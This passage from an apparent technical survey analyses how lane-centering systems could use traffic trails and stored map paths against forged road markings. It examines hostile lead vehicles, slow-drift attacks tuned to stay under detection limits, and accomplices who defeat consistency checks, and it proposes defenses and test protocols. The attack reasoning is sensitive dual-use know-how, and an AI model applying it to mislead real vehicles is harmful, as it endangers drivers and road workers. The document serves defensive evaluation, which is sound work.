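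These descriptions from the company and the press concern missing lines. Using a stored path to reject a line that the camera clearly detects goes further. It is closer to LaneGuard's map check, but uses lanes instead of whole roads. It should work well against a recent forgery, for the same reason as the map in the 2023 patent application described earlier.

### Positioning, coverage and freshness

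A stored path is useful only if the car can locate itself relative to that path. Any sideways error in the car's position causes an equal error in the lane estimate. An error along the road matters too, as it did for LaneGuard. If the car's position is wrong by 5 m along the road, the stored path is off sideways by about 0.3 m when the car is 30 m into a bend with a radius of 500 m. That is enough to use up the 0.285 m of room the RAV4 has on a narrow local road.

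Satellite positioning alone is a poor solution because, as Mobileye points out, precise receivers are expensive and don't work in some places, such as tunnels and streets between tall buildings. A car can instead measure its position relative to mapped signs and poles. If the map places both a pole and the nearby lane 2 m too far north, the errors cancel. Mobileye therefore puts local accuracy ahead of accuracy in global coordinates.

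Coverage depends on how many contributing vehicles use a road. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an industry magazine, reported that more than one million vehicles had contributed over 700 million km. Mobileye's *Cloud-Enhanced Driver-Assist* later put the number of vehicles at more than 1.5 million. These totals don't show how often a contributing car passes any particular place.

Suppose that one vehicle in 1,000 contributes its path, and that the map needs ten drives in a lane before it is reliable, similar to the minimum in the 2023 patent application. An average urban interstate lane in the US would collect ten drives in about 19 hours. Rural principal arterials in South Dakota, excluding freeways, carry only 773 vehicles per lane per day according to FHWA, so collecting ten drives there would take about 13 days. Stored paths help on quiet roads because they combine days of traffic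 that a car couldn't see in one moment, but they take longest to collect on the quietest roads.

The same delay occurs whenever the road changes. HERE, a map company that has worked with Mobileye, argues that maps for automated cars must "heal" as quickly as possible. Mobileye detects changes automatically from its many contributing cars and updates the map in near-real time. But even a perfect system has to wait for a contributing car to pass, and usually for several, since one unusual path could come from a driver avoiding a pothole.

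Roadworks are the clearest danger. If workers close a lane and paint temporary lines around it, the stored path still leads into the closed area. A system that compares road markings with the map cannot easily distinguish these lines from forged ones, since both appeared after the last update and contradict years of earlier driving. If the system overrides the markings and follows the stored path, it could steer the car toward the workers.

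Live traffic can resolve this disagreement. If the vehicles ahead follow the new lines, the road has probably changed. If they keep to the stored path instead, the lines are more likely to be false or left over from earlier work. On an empty road, the system needs other evidence, such as cones, barriers or warning signs. Without any, slowing down and alerting the driver is justified, but disregarding the painted lines is not.

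### Handing control back

When there are no other vehicles whose paths can be used to check the lane detector, a carmaker could have the system return control to the driver instead of relying on the detector alone. The driver doesn't steer by the detector's output, so a patch that bends the detected lines has no direct effect on a car steered by hand. The handover can also be gradual, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

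If vehicles arrived at random on the Ohio arterial, a rule that required both lines and a vehicle within 3 seconds would switch lane centering off for about 79% of the average driver's time. Repeated handovers as vehicles came and went would also be tiresome and could confuse drivers about whether they or the system was steering. BMW's Assisted Driving Plus and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot can require a vehicle ahead because they are designed for dense, slow traffic, where there is nearly always one.

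Where a recent stored path exists, it is the better second source, because it keeps the function available without a lead vehicle. Where there is neither traffic nor a stored path, a carmaker could let the car keep steering by the lines but check more strictly that the driver is watching, and return control to the driver if the lines shift abruptly. A forged line that bends away gradually would not trigger that handover, so the driver would have to notice the drift.

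## Lead vehicles driven to mislead

A single vehicle whose driver wants to cause harm can be more dangerous than an empty road, which gives a car no traffic cues. That driver could travel ahead of the ego vehicle along a path chosen to make its software adopt a wrong lane, leading it toward a barrier, the shoulder or oncoming traffic.

Trail following limits what an attacker driving the lead vehicle can do. The ego vehicle goes where the lead vehicle went, so an attacker who wants to lead it off the road has to drive off the road first. Steering toward the lead vehicle's current position gives less protection, because in a bend the ego vehicle cuts inside the lead vehicle's path and can end up where the attacker never drove.

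### Four cases

The danger depends on which lines the camera can see and how many vehicles take part. The table applies the four combination rules to four cases, using the errors from the earlier worked example. In these cases, the hostile vehicles drive 0.8 m off center unless the table gives another distance.

| Case | Fallback rule | Weighted average | Selection by reliability | Consistency check with override |
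|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle, no visible lines | Follows the vehicle | Follows the vehicle | Follows the vehicle | Has nothing to compare |
| One vehicle, true lines visible | Follows the lines | 0.06 m off center | Follows the lines | Follows the vehicle if it is over 1.09 m off |
| One vehicle that agrees with a forged marking | Follows the marking | Follows the marking | Follows the marking | Raises no alarm |
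| Four vehicles together, true lines visible | Follows the lines | 0.20 m off center | Probably follows the lines | Follows the vehicles if they are over 0.60 m off |

With no visible lines, a lone vehicle defeats every rule, because its trail is the only lane estimate the software has.

A lone attacker has a much harder task when the lane markings are correct. The trail has only 8% of the weight in the average, so the attacker's vehicle would have to be almost 10 m to the side to draw a RAV4 to the edge of its highway lane. An override that trusts one vehicle weakens this protection, because an attacker could trigger it by driving slightly over the line, and the car would then leave a correctly marked lane. Without an override, the attacker could still cause false warnings or unnecessary braking.

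An accomplice who drives along a forged marking defeats the consistency check, because the lane estimate from the accomplice's path agrees with the one from the marking. The estimates also agree when the lead vehicle's own software has misread the marking. Under a fallback rule, an attacker needs no accomplice, because the car would follow the marking anyway.

Several vehicles acting together defeat the requirement for several witnesses. They would also defeat BMW's patented method, which goes by the majority of vehicles.

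On a marked road, the fallback rule is the safest of the four against a hostile driver, but it gives no protection against forged paint. Giving traffic more weight relative to paint makes the car more vulnerable to anyone who can control that traffic.

### The limit on a slow drift

A sudden swerve is easy to recognize, so a careful attacker would drift. Suppose the system accepts up to 0.3 m/s of sideways motion from a lead vehicle as normal. The time a RAV4 needs to reach the edge of a highway lane is then

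t = 0.735 m ÷ 0.3 m/s = 2.45 s

This is just under the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allowed for a driver's reaction. On the narrower local road, the car would reach the lane edge in 0.95 seconds.

The driver has 2.45 seconds only if they start to react as soon as the drift begins. Sober drivers wander by about 0.2 m in normal driving, so a driver might not notice the drift until the car is 0.3 m off center. That leaves only 0.435 m, which the car would cover in 1.45 seconds. To give the driver 2.5 seconds from that point, the system would have to limit accepted motion to 0.17 m/s.

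The heading rule for detecting lane changes would miss a drift this slow, because a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and drifting at 0.3 m/s points only 0.9° away from the lane. With the example settings given earlier, the running-total test raises an alarm after 1.5 seconds, when the vehicle has drifted 0.45 m. A car following with a 2-second headway would not yet have begun to copy the drift. But the test works only if the software still has a good estimate of the true lane. Without lane markings, the software may mistake the drift for a gentle bend and adjust its estimate to match.

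A lower limit gives the driver more time, but the system then has to reject more real bends. When a lead vehicle enters a bend of radius R and the ego vehicle is still on the straight, one headway h behind, the lead vehicle's sideways speed rises to about v²h/R. With a limit of u, the system can therefore follow only bends with a radius of at least

R = v²h/u

The table uses a headway of 2 seconds.

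| Accepted sideways motion | Time to highway lane edge | Time to local-road lane edge | Tightest bend at 20 m/s | Tightest bend at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 2.45 s | 0.95 s | 2,670 m | 170 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 3.7 s | 1.4 s | 4,000 m | 250 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 7.4 s | 2.9 s | 8,000 m | 500 m |

At 20 m/s, even the loosest of these limits rules out ordinary highway bends. In a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car limited to 0.3 m/s of sideways motion would reach the outer edge of a highway lane about 1.7 seconds after the bend began, or 1.5 seconds with a limit of 0.1 m/s. At 5 m/s, the strictest limit is practical because it still allows a 500 m bend.

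At higher speeds, a system could apply the limit only to motion that other evidence doesn't explain. For example, if a map or a guardrail shows a bend, the software can allow the sideways motion that the bend requires and apply the limit to the rest.

*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) describes production cars that increased their steering angle too gradually in sharp bends and drifted off center, or even out of the lane. The researchers suspect the cause is a safety limit on steering torque or on how fast the steering angle can change.

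### Experiments that changed a car's steering

The experiments described here show ways a hostile driver can affect an automated car, only some of which involve steering. None of the experiments tested an attack on a lane estimate built from another vehicle's trail.

*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to lane centering. It describes attacks on openpilot in simulation, using a program called Acero that controls another car near the victim. At each step, Acero tries several combinations of throttle, brake and steering, rewinding the simulation after each one, and keeps the combination that most reduces the victim's safety margin. The attacking car has to obey speed limits and signals, stay on the correct side of the road and avoid collisions, so its driver could deny any bad intent.

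In roundabouts, openpilot v0.8.6 left its lane in 63 of 500 runs (12.6%) and hit a fixed object in 6 of them. When Song and colleagues added other road users and varied the weather, lane departures fell to 38. They attribute the drop to the other vehicles, which left the attacker less room to maneuver. That is plausible, but the weather also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of traffic.

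Song and colleagues sorted the lane departures caused by the attacks into five groups, and traced two to a blocked view and three to perception errors. The attacks did not work by getting openpilot to follow a false trail. In one example, the attacking car hid a bend from the camera for about a second, then turned. openpilot drove straight on and hit a wall, though it might have made the turn if it had followed the attacker's trail.

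The attacks also often failed when the maneuvers were inexact or the weather changed. When Song and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's commands, to imitate a human driver, the attacks on openpilot succeeded about 25% of the time. They also replayed one attack from each group in 14 kinds of weather, and on average the attacks on openpilot worked in 37% of those conditions.

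The researchers mention one incident from a real road, a 2020 video in which a passing car caused Tesla's Autopilot to steer off the road until the Tesla's driver intervened. They describe the passing car's driver as aggressive, not malicious.

A lead vehicle can also carry something that misleads the camera. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, simulated an attacking vehicle with a screen on its rear, driving about 12 m ahead of the victim. The screen showed patterns designed to steer two end-to-end driving models, and the attacking vehicle changed the pattern in response to the victim's behaviour. Each model ended up at the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. In a physical indoor test with miniature cars, the patterns also changed a car's steering.

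The images on the screen caused this strong effect on steering, so it is not evidence that the models follow a lead vehicle's path. In one simulated run, the lead vehicle's path did not control the victim by itself. The victim began to turn left, as its own route required, although the vehicle in front was going straight. It went straight only after the attacker switched to a stronger pattern.

Wrong predictions about other vehicles can affect steering too. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) designed realistic vehicle movements that raised the error of prediction models by more than 50%. In simulation, the wrong predictions could cause an automated car to drive off the road or hit another vehicle. The car was reacting to where it expected the other vehicle to go, not using that vehicle to find its lane.

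### Experiments on braking, prediction and tracking

Small movements can cause large prediction errors. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested three prediction models on three sets of recorded traffic. They shifted a vehicle's recorded positions by at most 1 m and kept its speed and acceleration within normal ranges. This raised the average prediction error by about 150%. In 62% of the attacks, the predicted path was off by more than half a lane width on average.

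Most of those tests changed only a prediction, but in one case study the false prediction also affected braking. A vehicle beside the automated car stayed within 0.5 m of its normal path, but the software predicted that it would cut in. The software therefore planned to brake at 12 m/s², harder than most cars can on a dry road. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the attack in simulation on Apollo 6.0, automated-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu.

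A vehicle's trail should be less sensitive to misleading driving than a prediction of its path, because the trail records where the vehicle has been. If a vehicle moves 0.5 m off its normal path, its trail also moves by 0.5 m, while a prediction may extend that movement several seconds into the future. A lane estimate can lose this advantage if the software extends the curve fitted to the trail beyond the lead vehicle.

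The attack also had less effect when it had to be sustained, which is necessary to steer a car out of its lane. On one set of city recordings, the average sideways error was 2.49 m when the attacker had to mislead a single prediction, but 0.95 m when the attacker had to mislead the software for 3 seconds.

A lead driver can also exploit adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) simulated a hostile driver at the front of a line of cars with this system. The attacker could make the cars behind collide with each other by accelerating and braking, without being involved in the crash. The simulated road was straight, and the attack affected only speed. It worked most often when the cars kept gaps of 7 to 9 m, and least often at gaps of 11 m or more.

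At 20 m/s, 11 m is a headway of about half a second, so the longer gaps that cruise control normally keeps should protect against most of these attacks. But longer gaps also make trail following less accurate.

When cars share their positions by radio, an attacker may be able to mislead them by reporting a false path instead of driving one. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a simulated attacker that falsified its position by no more than 0.5 m in the data it shared with the victim. The victim braked without reason on 9 of 12 roads, slowing by an average of 11.7 km/h. The attack changed the victim's speed, not its steering, but it is still relevant to the General Motors patent described earlier, which relies on positions received by radio.

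Attacks on tracking come closer to corrupting a trail, because a trail consists of tracked positions. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) used patterns on a vehicle to shift the position at which the software detected it. The tracker then calculated a false sideways speed and could keep following an imaginary vehicle for up to 2 seconds after the detector had recovered. On 20 recorded video clips, fooling the detector in three consecutive images was enough for the attack to succeed in nearly every case.

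Jia and colleagues altered recorded images and did not control a car, so the emergency stops and collisions they warn about are inferences. They also attacked a tracker that used only a camera. Radar measures a vehicle's position separately, so a system that requires radar and camera to agree, as Lundquist and Schön's did, should be harder to mislead this way.

Other recent work shows that unusual traffic is hard for learned planners, but not how it affects lane estimation. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports lower overall driving scores for the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD when surrounding vehicles cut in, merged or braked suddenly. *Challenger* (2025) describes a generated scene in which UniAD wrongly predicted that a vehicle on the right would turn, and failed to give way. Of these studies, only *AED* (2025) was designed around cooperating attackers. Two or three simulated vehicles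 learned to cause collisions together, but their targets were driving policies in a simplified simulator, not systems that find lanes.

### What each attack costs

A patch on the road can affect many cars, even when the person who laid it is far away. On the Ohio arterial described earlier, 4,693 vehicles a day use each lane. If one in 100 were running a vulnerable system, about 47 vulnerable vehicles would encounter a patch in one lane each day.

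A hostile driver has to be present and can affect only one car, or a short queue, at a time. The driver's license plate is visible to the victim's camera, and anyone who leads a car toward a barrier must approach the barrier too. Attacking with several vehicles adds to these difficulties, since each needs a driver or an automated system and all must stay close to the same target.

But a driver, unlike a patch, can choose a particular victim and respond to what that car does. A driver can also claim to have been careless. Drifting is normal on a road without visible lines, so nobody could prove intent from one incident, although repeated incidents would be harder to explain.

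Both kinds of attacker need to know something about the victim's software. Sato and colleagues assumed that an attacker could buy or rent the same model of car and study it. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues point out that an attack that works on one automated car can be repeated on others with predictable results, whereas human drivers respond in different ways. Each further attack therefore takes less effort, although someone still has to drive the lead vehicle.

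Paint is therefore cheaper than a misleading lead vehicle for anyone who wants to harm strangers at random. A consistency check can still fail, but if it forces an attacker to add a vehicle and a driver to a forged marking, it makes the attack much more expensive. The check provides no such benefit on an unmarked road, because there is no second estimate to compare.

### Defenses against a misleading vehicle

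Where there is enough traffic, the best defense is to require several independent vehicles. As with innocent lane changes, the median is safer than the average. With the errors from the worked example, one hostile vehicle out of four moves the median by only about 0.15 m, however far to the side it drives. Two hostile vehicles out of four can make the median unreliable too.

Other traffic helps only if the software compares the vehicles. Zhang and colleagues removed half or all of the surrounding road users from their recordings, and the attacks caused about the same prediction error as before. Cars that use radio reports should confirm with their own sensors that each vehicle exists, because one transmitter could send reports that appear to come from several vehicles.

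Limits on how fast the steering can change protect against a sudden swerve, but not against a drift that needs a change in direction of less than 1°. A limit on total sideways movement is more useful. The software could prevent any one lead vehicle from drawing the car more than 0.4 m from the lane center last confirmed from painted lines. But once the lines are gone, the car has to estimate where that center is from its own motion. At 20 m/s, a gyroscope error of 0.1° per second shifts the estimate by about 0.44 m in 5 seconds, and an unexpected bend would make the estimate unusable sooner. After a few seconds, the car should find another source of lane position or return control to the driver.

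The road-edge check described earlier provides a firmer boundary, whatever the vehicle ahead does. But it still allows a path into a neighboring lane, which may carry oncoming traffic on an undivided road. Snow can also cover both the curb and the lane lines.

The software can reasonably drop a vehicle whose path conflicts with the others when there is a clear majority. With only two vehicles, it can't determine which one is wrong. If an accomplice is driving along a forged marking, the software may drop the honest driver's vehicle instead. If the conflict can't be resolved, it is safer to use neither vehicle's path and alert the driver of the assisted car.

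Software could also look for suspicious movement in a single vehicle's path. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their attacks involved frequent changes in acceleration. A detector based on this caught 88% of the attacks but also flagged 27% of normal paths. If its errors were independent, four honest vehicles would all pass only 28% of the time. The detector might also miss a slow, steady drift, which involves few changes in acceleration.

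Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a prediction model on hostile examples. Its performance improved by 46% under attack and fell by 3% in normal traffic. A learned path planner might benefit from similar training with misleading lead vehicles, but this experiment concerned predictions of where other vehicles would go.

For steering attacks like the one with the screen, Sun and colleagues suggest checking the camera against maps, satellite positions and motion sensors. A detailed map would also help against a lone vehicle on a road without visible lines, if the car could locate itself accurately enough. Without such a map, low speed is the most dependable protection. In a slow queue, the system can limit the sideways motion it accepts to 0.1 m/s and still follow ordinary highway bends. This limit gives the driver about 7 seconds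 to notice that the vehicle ahead is leading the car out of its lane.

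## Testing whether traffic cues protect against forged markings

Suppose a carmaker claims that its lane centering resists forged markings because it also uses the paths of other vehicles. An evaluator has to test whether the car stays in its lane when the markings are forged, and whether the other vehicles' paths are the reason. Using those paths might also steer the car wrongly on ordinary roads, so the evaluator needs to measure how often that happens.

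A demonstration on an unmarked road can't show that traffic cues protect against forged markings, because a car that uses those cues only when it finds no lines could also pass. The tests have to vary the lines and the traffic separately.

### A test matrix

Each cell shows what the evaluator learns from that combination.

| Lines | No traffic | One vehicle staying in its lane | One vehicle leaving its lane | Several vehicles staying in their lane |
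|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | How well the car normally keeps its lane | Whether a lead vehicle makes the steering worse | Whether the car follows a vehicle out of a correctly marked lane | Whether offsets that drivers share, as in bends, cause false alarms |
| Absent | Whether the system hands control back | How accurately the car follows a trail | Whether it recognizes a lane change without lines | Whether more vehicles improve the lane estimate |
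| Forged | How much harm the marking does alone | Whether one trail reduces the harm | Whether the vehicle's departure hides the forgery | Whether agreement among drivers triggers an override |

The test case with forged lines and a departing vehicle needs two versions. If the vehicle leaves toward the same side as the false line, the lane estimates from the markings and the vehicle's path agree, so a consistency check should raise no alarm, just as if the other driver were the attacker's accomplice. If the vehicle leaves toward the other side, the estimates disagree and both are wrong, so the safest response is to warn the driver and slow down.

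Drivers of the other vehicles should switch off their own lane centering. Otherwise the forged marking could mislead those systems too, and the test would measure a common-mode failure instead of the value of a human driver's path. A separate test, with lane centering left on, should cover that failure.

The evaluator should also vary the size of the false shift to find the smallest one that takes the car out of its lane without an alarm, since an attacker who knows the system would aim for that shift.

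### Isolating the effect of traffic

The most important comparison is between a forged line with no lead vehicle and the same forged line with a lead vehicle that stays in the true lane. Speed, lighting and starting position must be the same in both. The gap to the lead vehicle must also be the same in every run that has one, because it affects the accuracy of the trail and how much of the road the camera can see.

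A car that slows down behind another vehicle drifts less for the same steering error, even if its software doesn't use the other vehicle's path. The lead vehicle should therefore hold the test speed so that the car behind doesn't need to brake.

Even true lines don't keep a car exactly centered, so each forged run needs a matching run with true lines. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which tested four types of lane detector, handles this by measuring deviation between the paths driven with and without the attack. Applied to traffic, the effect of the marking is

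E = max |y_forged(x) − y_true(x)|

where y is the car's sideways position and x its distance along the road. The evaluator calculates E once without traffic and once with the lead vehicle present in both runs. If E is 0.8 m alone and 0.3 m behind a lead vehicle, the vehicle has reduced the harm by 0.5 m.

The car may stray less behind a lead vehicle only because that vehicle hides part of the forged marking from the camera. To test this, a further run can have the lead vehicle keep the same gap but follow the forged lane, so that it hides a similar amount of paint while its path supports the false line. If the car goes equally far off course in both runs, the benefit came from hidden paint. If it stays closer to the true lane only when the lead vehicle does, the software is using the lead vehicle's path.

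This comparison works for a learned path planner as well, because the evaluator needs only the car's movements and no access to the network.

### What to measure

**Peak lateral deviation** is the largest value of E in a run. The evaluator should report both the deviation and whether it exceeded the 0.735 m limit used earlier, because a pass-or-fail count would not show a reduction from 1.5 m to 0.8 m.

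**Time to leave the lane** is the interval from when the forged and true paths separate to when the car touches the true lane line. Measuring from when the marking comes into view would be less precise because, in simulations by Sato and colleagues, the car first moved toward the lane center to correct its starting position before veering toward the barrier or truck.

An average of these times can be misleading because it leaves out runs in which the car never leaves the lane. Suppose that without traffic the car leaves after 1 second in five runs and after 3 seconds in another five, for an average of 2 seconds. If a lead vehicle prevents all the slow departures, the average falls to 1 second even though half as many runs fail. The share of runs still in the lane after 1, 2.5 and 5 seconds is a better measure.

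The **share of runs with an alarm** should include only alarms that leave the driver time to act. An alarm half a second before the car reaches the lane edge is of little use, so the evaluator should separately count runs with at least 2.5 seconds of warning.

**Wrong overrides** happen when the car follows traffic instead of a correct lane marking. They are most naturally counted per 1,000 km of ordinary driving. A reviewer has to decide from video whether the traffic or the marking was right, especially in roadworks.

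### Why wrong overrides need ordinary driving

Staged tests can show that a wrong override is possible, but not how often it happens. The rate depends on how often real drivers take exits, cut bends, follow ruts in snow or pass through roadworks, and in a staged test the evaluator chooses those frequencies.

Testing a system only against attacks can make a poor one look good, because it leaves out false alarms like those LaneGuard raised in ordinary driving. Driving on public roads also reveals mistakes in situations that nobody staged. For example, IIHS drivers saw cars follow traffic into exit lanes.

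Showing that wrong overrides are rare requires a long test drive. If they happen at random and none occurs in D kilometers, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 3/D per kilometer. After 2,000 km without one, the true rate could still be 1.5 per 1,000 km, or about 22 a year for someone who drives 15,000 km. Ruling out more than one a year would take 45,000 km without a wrong override.

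Carmakers can cover such distances in shadow mode, in which the software runs in a car but does not steer it. The software records each moment when it would have overridden the lines, and reviewers check them later. This gives a good count of wrong decisions, but it doesn't show how far the car would have moved or whether the driver would have corrected it.

### How many runs are enough

If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is

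(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 4.9%, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 runs is 5%. Sixty runs without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. For n runs without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such runs. A single failure in 60 runs raises the limit to 7.7%.

The word "independent" is important here. Running the same deterministic simulation 60 times is one run, because the result is identical each time. Repeats at one site are also less informative than they seem, since they share the same paint, light and road shape. Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs at each of six sites, and results at the same site have a correlation of 0.5. The 60 runs are then worth only

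60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 11

independent ones, and even a perfect record allows a failure rate of about 24%. Adding sites, lead drivers and marking designs would help more than repeating the same run.

If the car leaves its lane in 50% of runs without a lead vehicle and 25% with one, the evaluator needs about 58 independent runs in each cell for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Sixty runs in each of the 12 cells would total 720, which is easy in simulation but very expensive on a track. If the budget is limited, most of the track runs should go to the pair of cells that isolates the effect of traffic.

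### Replay, simulation and track tests

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed video | Checking line detection, trails and alarms on real images | The car's steering has no effect on what the camera records |
| Closed-loop simulation | Measuring where the car goes over many varied runs | Simulated images and drivers may be unrealistic |
| Track test | Testing the whole car with real paint and sensors | Few runs and few road conditions |

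*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of approval rules for driver assistance from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, calls replay a form of open-loop testing. The software receives recorded data, but its decisions don't change that data. In closed-loop testing, the simulated surroundings respond to what the system does.

Replay is therefore reliable only until the software would have steered differently from the recorded car. If the software would have moved the car 0.3 m to the right, a lead vehicle 30 m ahead should appear about 0.6° further left, which is twice the bearing error assumed earlier. In the recording, the lead vehicle and the false line both still appear as they did from the recorded car's position, so replay can't show whether the error grows or corrects itself.

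Recorded vehicles also cannot react to the car being tested. This matters little for the lead vehicle, whose driver seldom responds to a small drift by the car behind, but more for a vehicle in the next lane, whose driver might brake or move over.

An evaluator could partly solve the problem by recalculating the images as the car drifts, as in the Dirty Road Patch study. In clips with a lead vehicle, the software would have to move both the road surface and that vehicle correctly, because an error in the vehicle's position would distort the traffic cue under test.

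Closed-loop simulation avoids this because it draws each image from the car's new position. But if every simulated lead vehicle follows the exact center of its lane, the trails will be more accurate than real ones and the protection will look better than it is. Simulated drivers should wander by about 0.2 m, as sober drivers do, and should share some offset from the lane center in bends.

A track test uses real sensors, but the evaluator has to tell the lead driver to ignore the forged marking. The test therefore can't show whether ordinary drivers would ignore it. An evaluator could study that in a driving simulator with drivers who don't know about the marking.

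The methods work best together. Replay can rule out, with little effort, systems that never raise an alarm. Simulation can cover the full matrix, and a smaller set of track runs can check whether the simulator predicts the right deviations. If the simulation and track results differ on the isolating pair, the track result should count for more.

### What official tests require

The *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing program, has no test with misleading markings. In its S-bend test, cars drive along a fully marked lane at 60, 80, 100 and 130 km/h. A car earns a full point for each speed at which it stays in the lane through both turns.

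In the cut-out test, the car follows another vehicle that moves 3.5 m sideways, without signaling, to avoid a stationary target. The lab keeps steering assistance on where possible, so the test already covers the case of genuine lane markings and one departing vehicle. But the score depends on whether the car avoids the target or slows down enough, not on whether it stays in its lane. A car that wrongly followed the lead vehicle out of the lane might also avoid the target.

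A lab could record lane position in these runs with little extra work, but the result would cover only abrupt departures. The protocol's dimensions imply that the lead vehicle changes lanes in just over 3 seconds and turns at most roughly 7° to 10° away from the lane direction. The gentler 5-second lane change in the earlier example reached only about 3°, so a system could reject the vehicle in this test and still follow one that drifts toward an exit.

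Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) reuses the S-bend and cut-out results for highway assistance, with different point totals. It adds a test in which the lab covers each sensor in turn. If the maker declares that covering a sensor doesn't affect lane guidance, the lab repeats the steering test to confirm this. An evaluator could similarly cover the radar during a test with a forged line. If the car still steers but drifts further than with the radar uncovered, the radar's tracking of other vehicles was probably helping. Covering a sensor doesn't reproduce the effect of a forged marking, though, because it only removes information, while a forged marking supplies false information with high confidence.

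To check how well cars read speed limits, Euro NCAP has labs drive at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries, with at least 10% of the distance at night. Labs could also record wrong overrides on these trips, although 2,000 km is too short to show that such errors are rare.

Regulation 171 applies before a car goes on sale. In its original version, the basic lane-keeping test uses a curved track with lines on both sides, and further tests include road edges or a single line. A cut-out test resembles Euro NCAP's, and the declared result is again whether the car avoids a collision. The authority must also assess the car in public traffic, including when lead vehicles vary their behavior. None of these tests specifies a misleading marking, but the authority may add its own tests and could include one without new rules.

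Under the original version, a car passes a basic test if it succeeds in two runs, and if one of the first two fails, the lab may repeat the test once. A system that fails one run in five would pass about 90% of the time, so a few runs prove little. The maker's separate evidence therefore matters more, and UNECE requires it to document success in at least 90% of the corresponding tests.

Those details come from the 2024 text, which later amendments have changed. The United Nations (2025) announced that the 01 series of amendments became binding on September 26, 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports the adoption of a 02 series, which is unlikely to take effect before the end of 2026 if it follows the same six-month process. The published summaries of both series focus on maneuvers that the car starts itself and on when drivers may take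 their hands off the wheel. They don't mention misleading markings, but a summary could leave out a change to a single test.

During the drafting of the 02 series, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the drafting group's chair replied that each series adds new uses and isn't meant to fix safety deficiencies. Approval under the regulation therefore doesn't show that a system is protected against forged paint.

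Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including lane-keeping functions that makers can have approved separately from Regulation 171. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* describes a 2020 change that added measurement tolerances to the lane-keeping tests. The tolerances make results easier to compare between labs, but they don't show whether the current tests include misleading markings or a departing lead vehicle. An evaluator should check the latest amendments before treating Regulation 79 approval as relevant to either.

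### Has anyone run the combined test?

Apparently no one has published a test of a working lane-centering system in which the road had a forged marking and a lead vehicle kept to the true lane. Carmakers may have run such tests privately, and a small study could easily be overlooked.

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this, because they simulated both a lead vehicle and the effects of a road patch. They also simulated a patch on the back of the lead vehicle, which made the system misjudge the distance to it. But they altered the network's output directly, so a traffic cue could not correct the lane estimate. They did this because only some patches cause a wrong prediction, and they wanted to test how well emergency braking and other safeguards worked once one did.

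The driving simulators that Sato and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues used could run the isolating pair if someone added a vehicle driving straight past the patch at a fixed gap.
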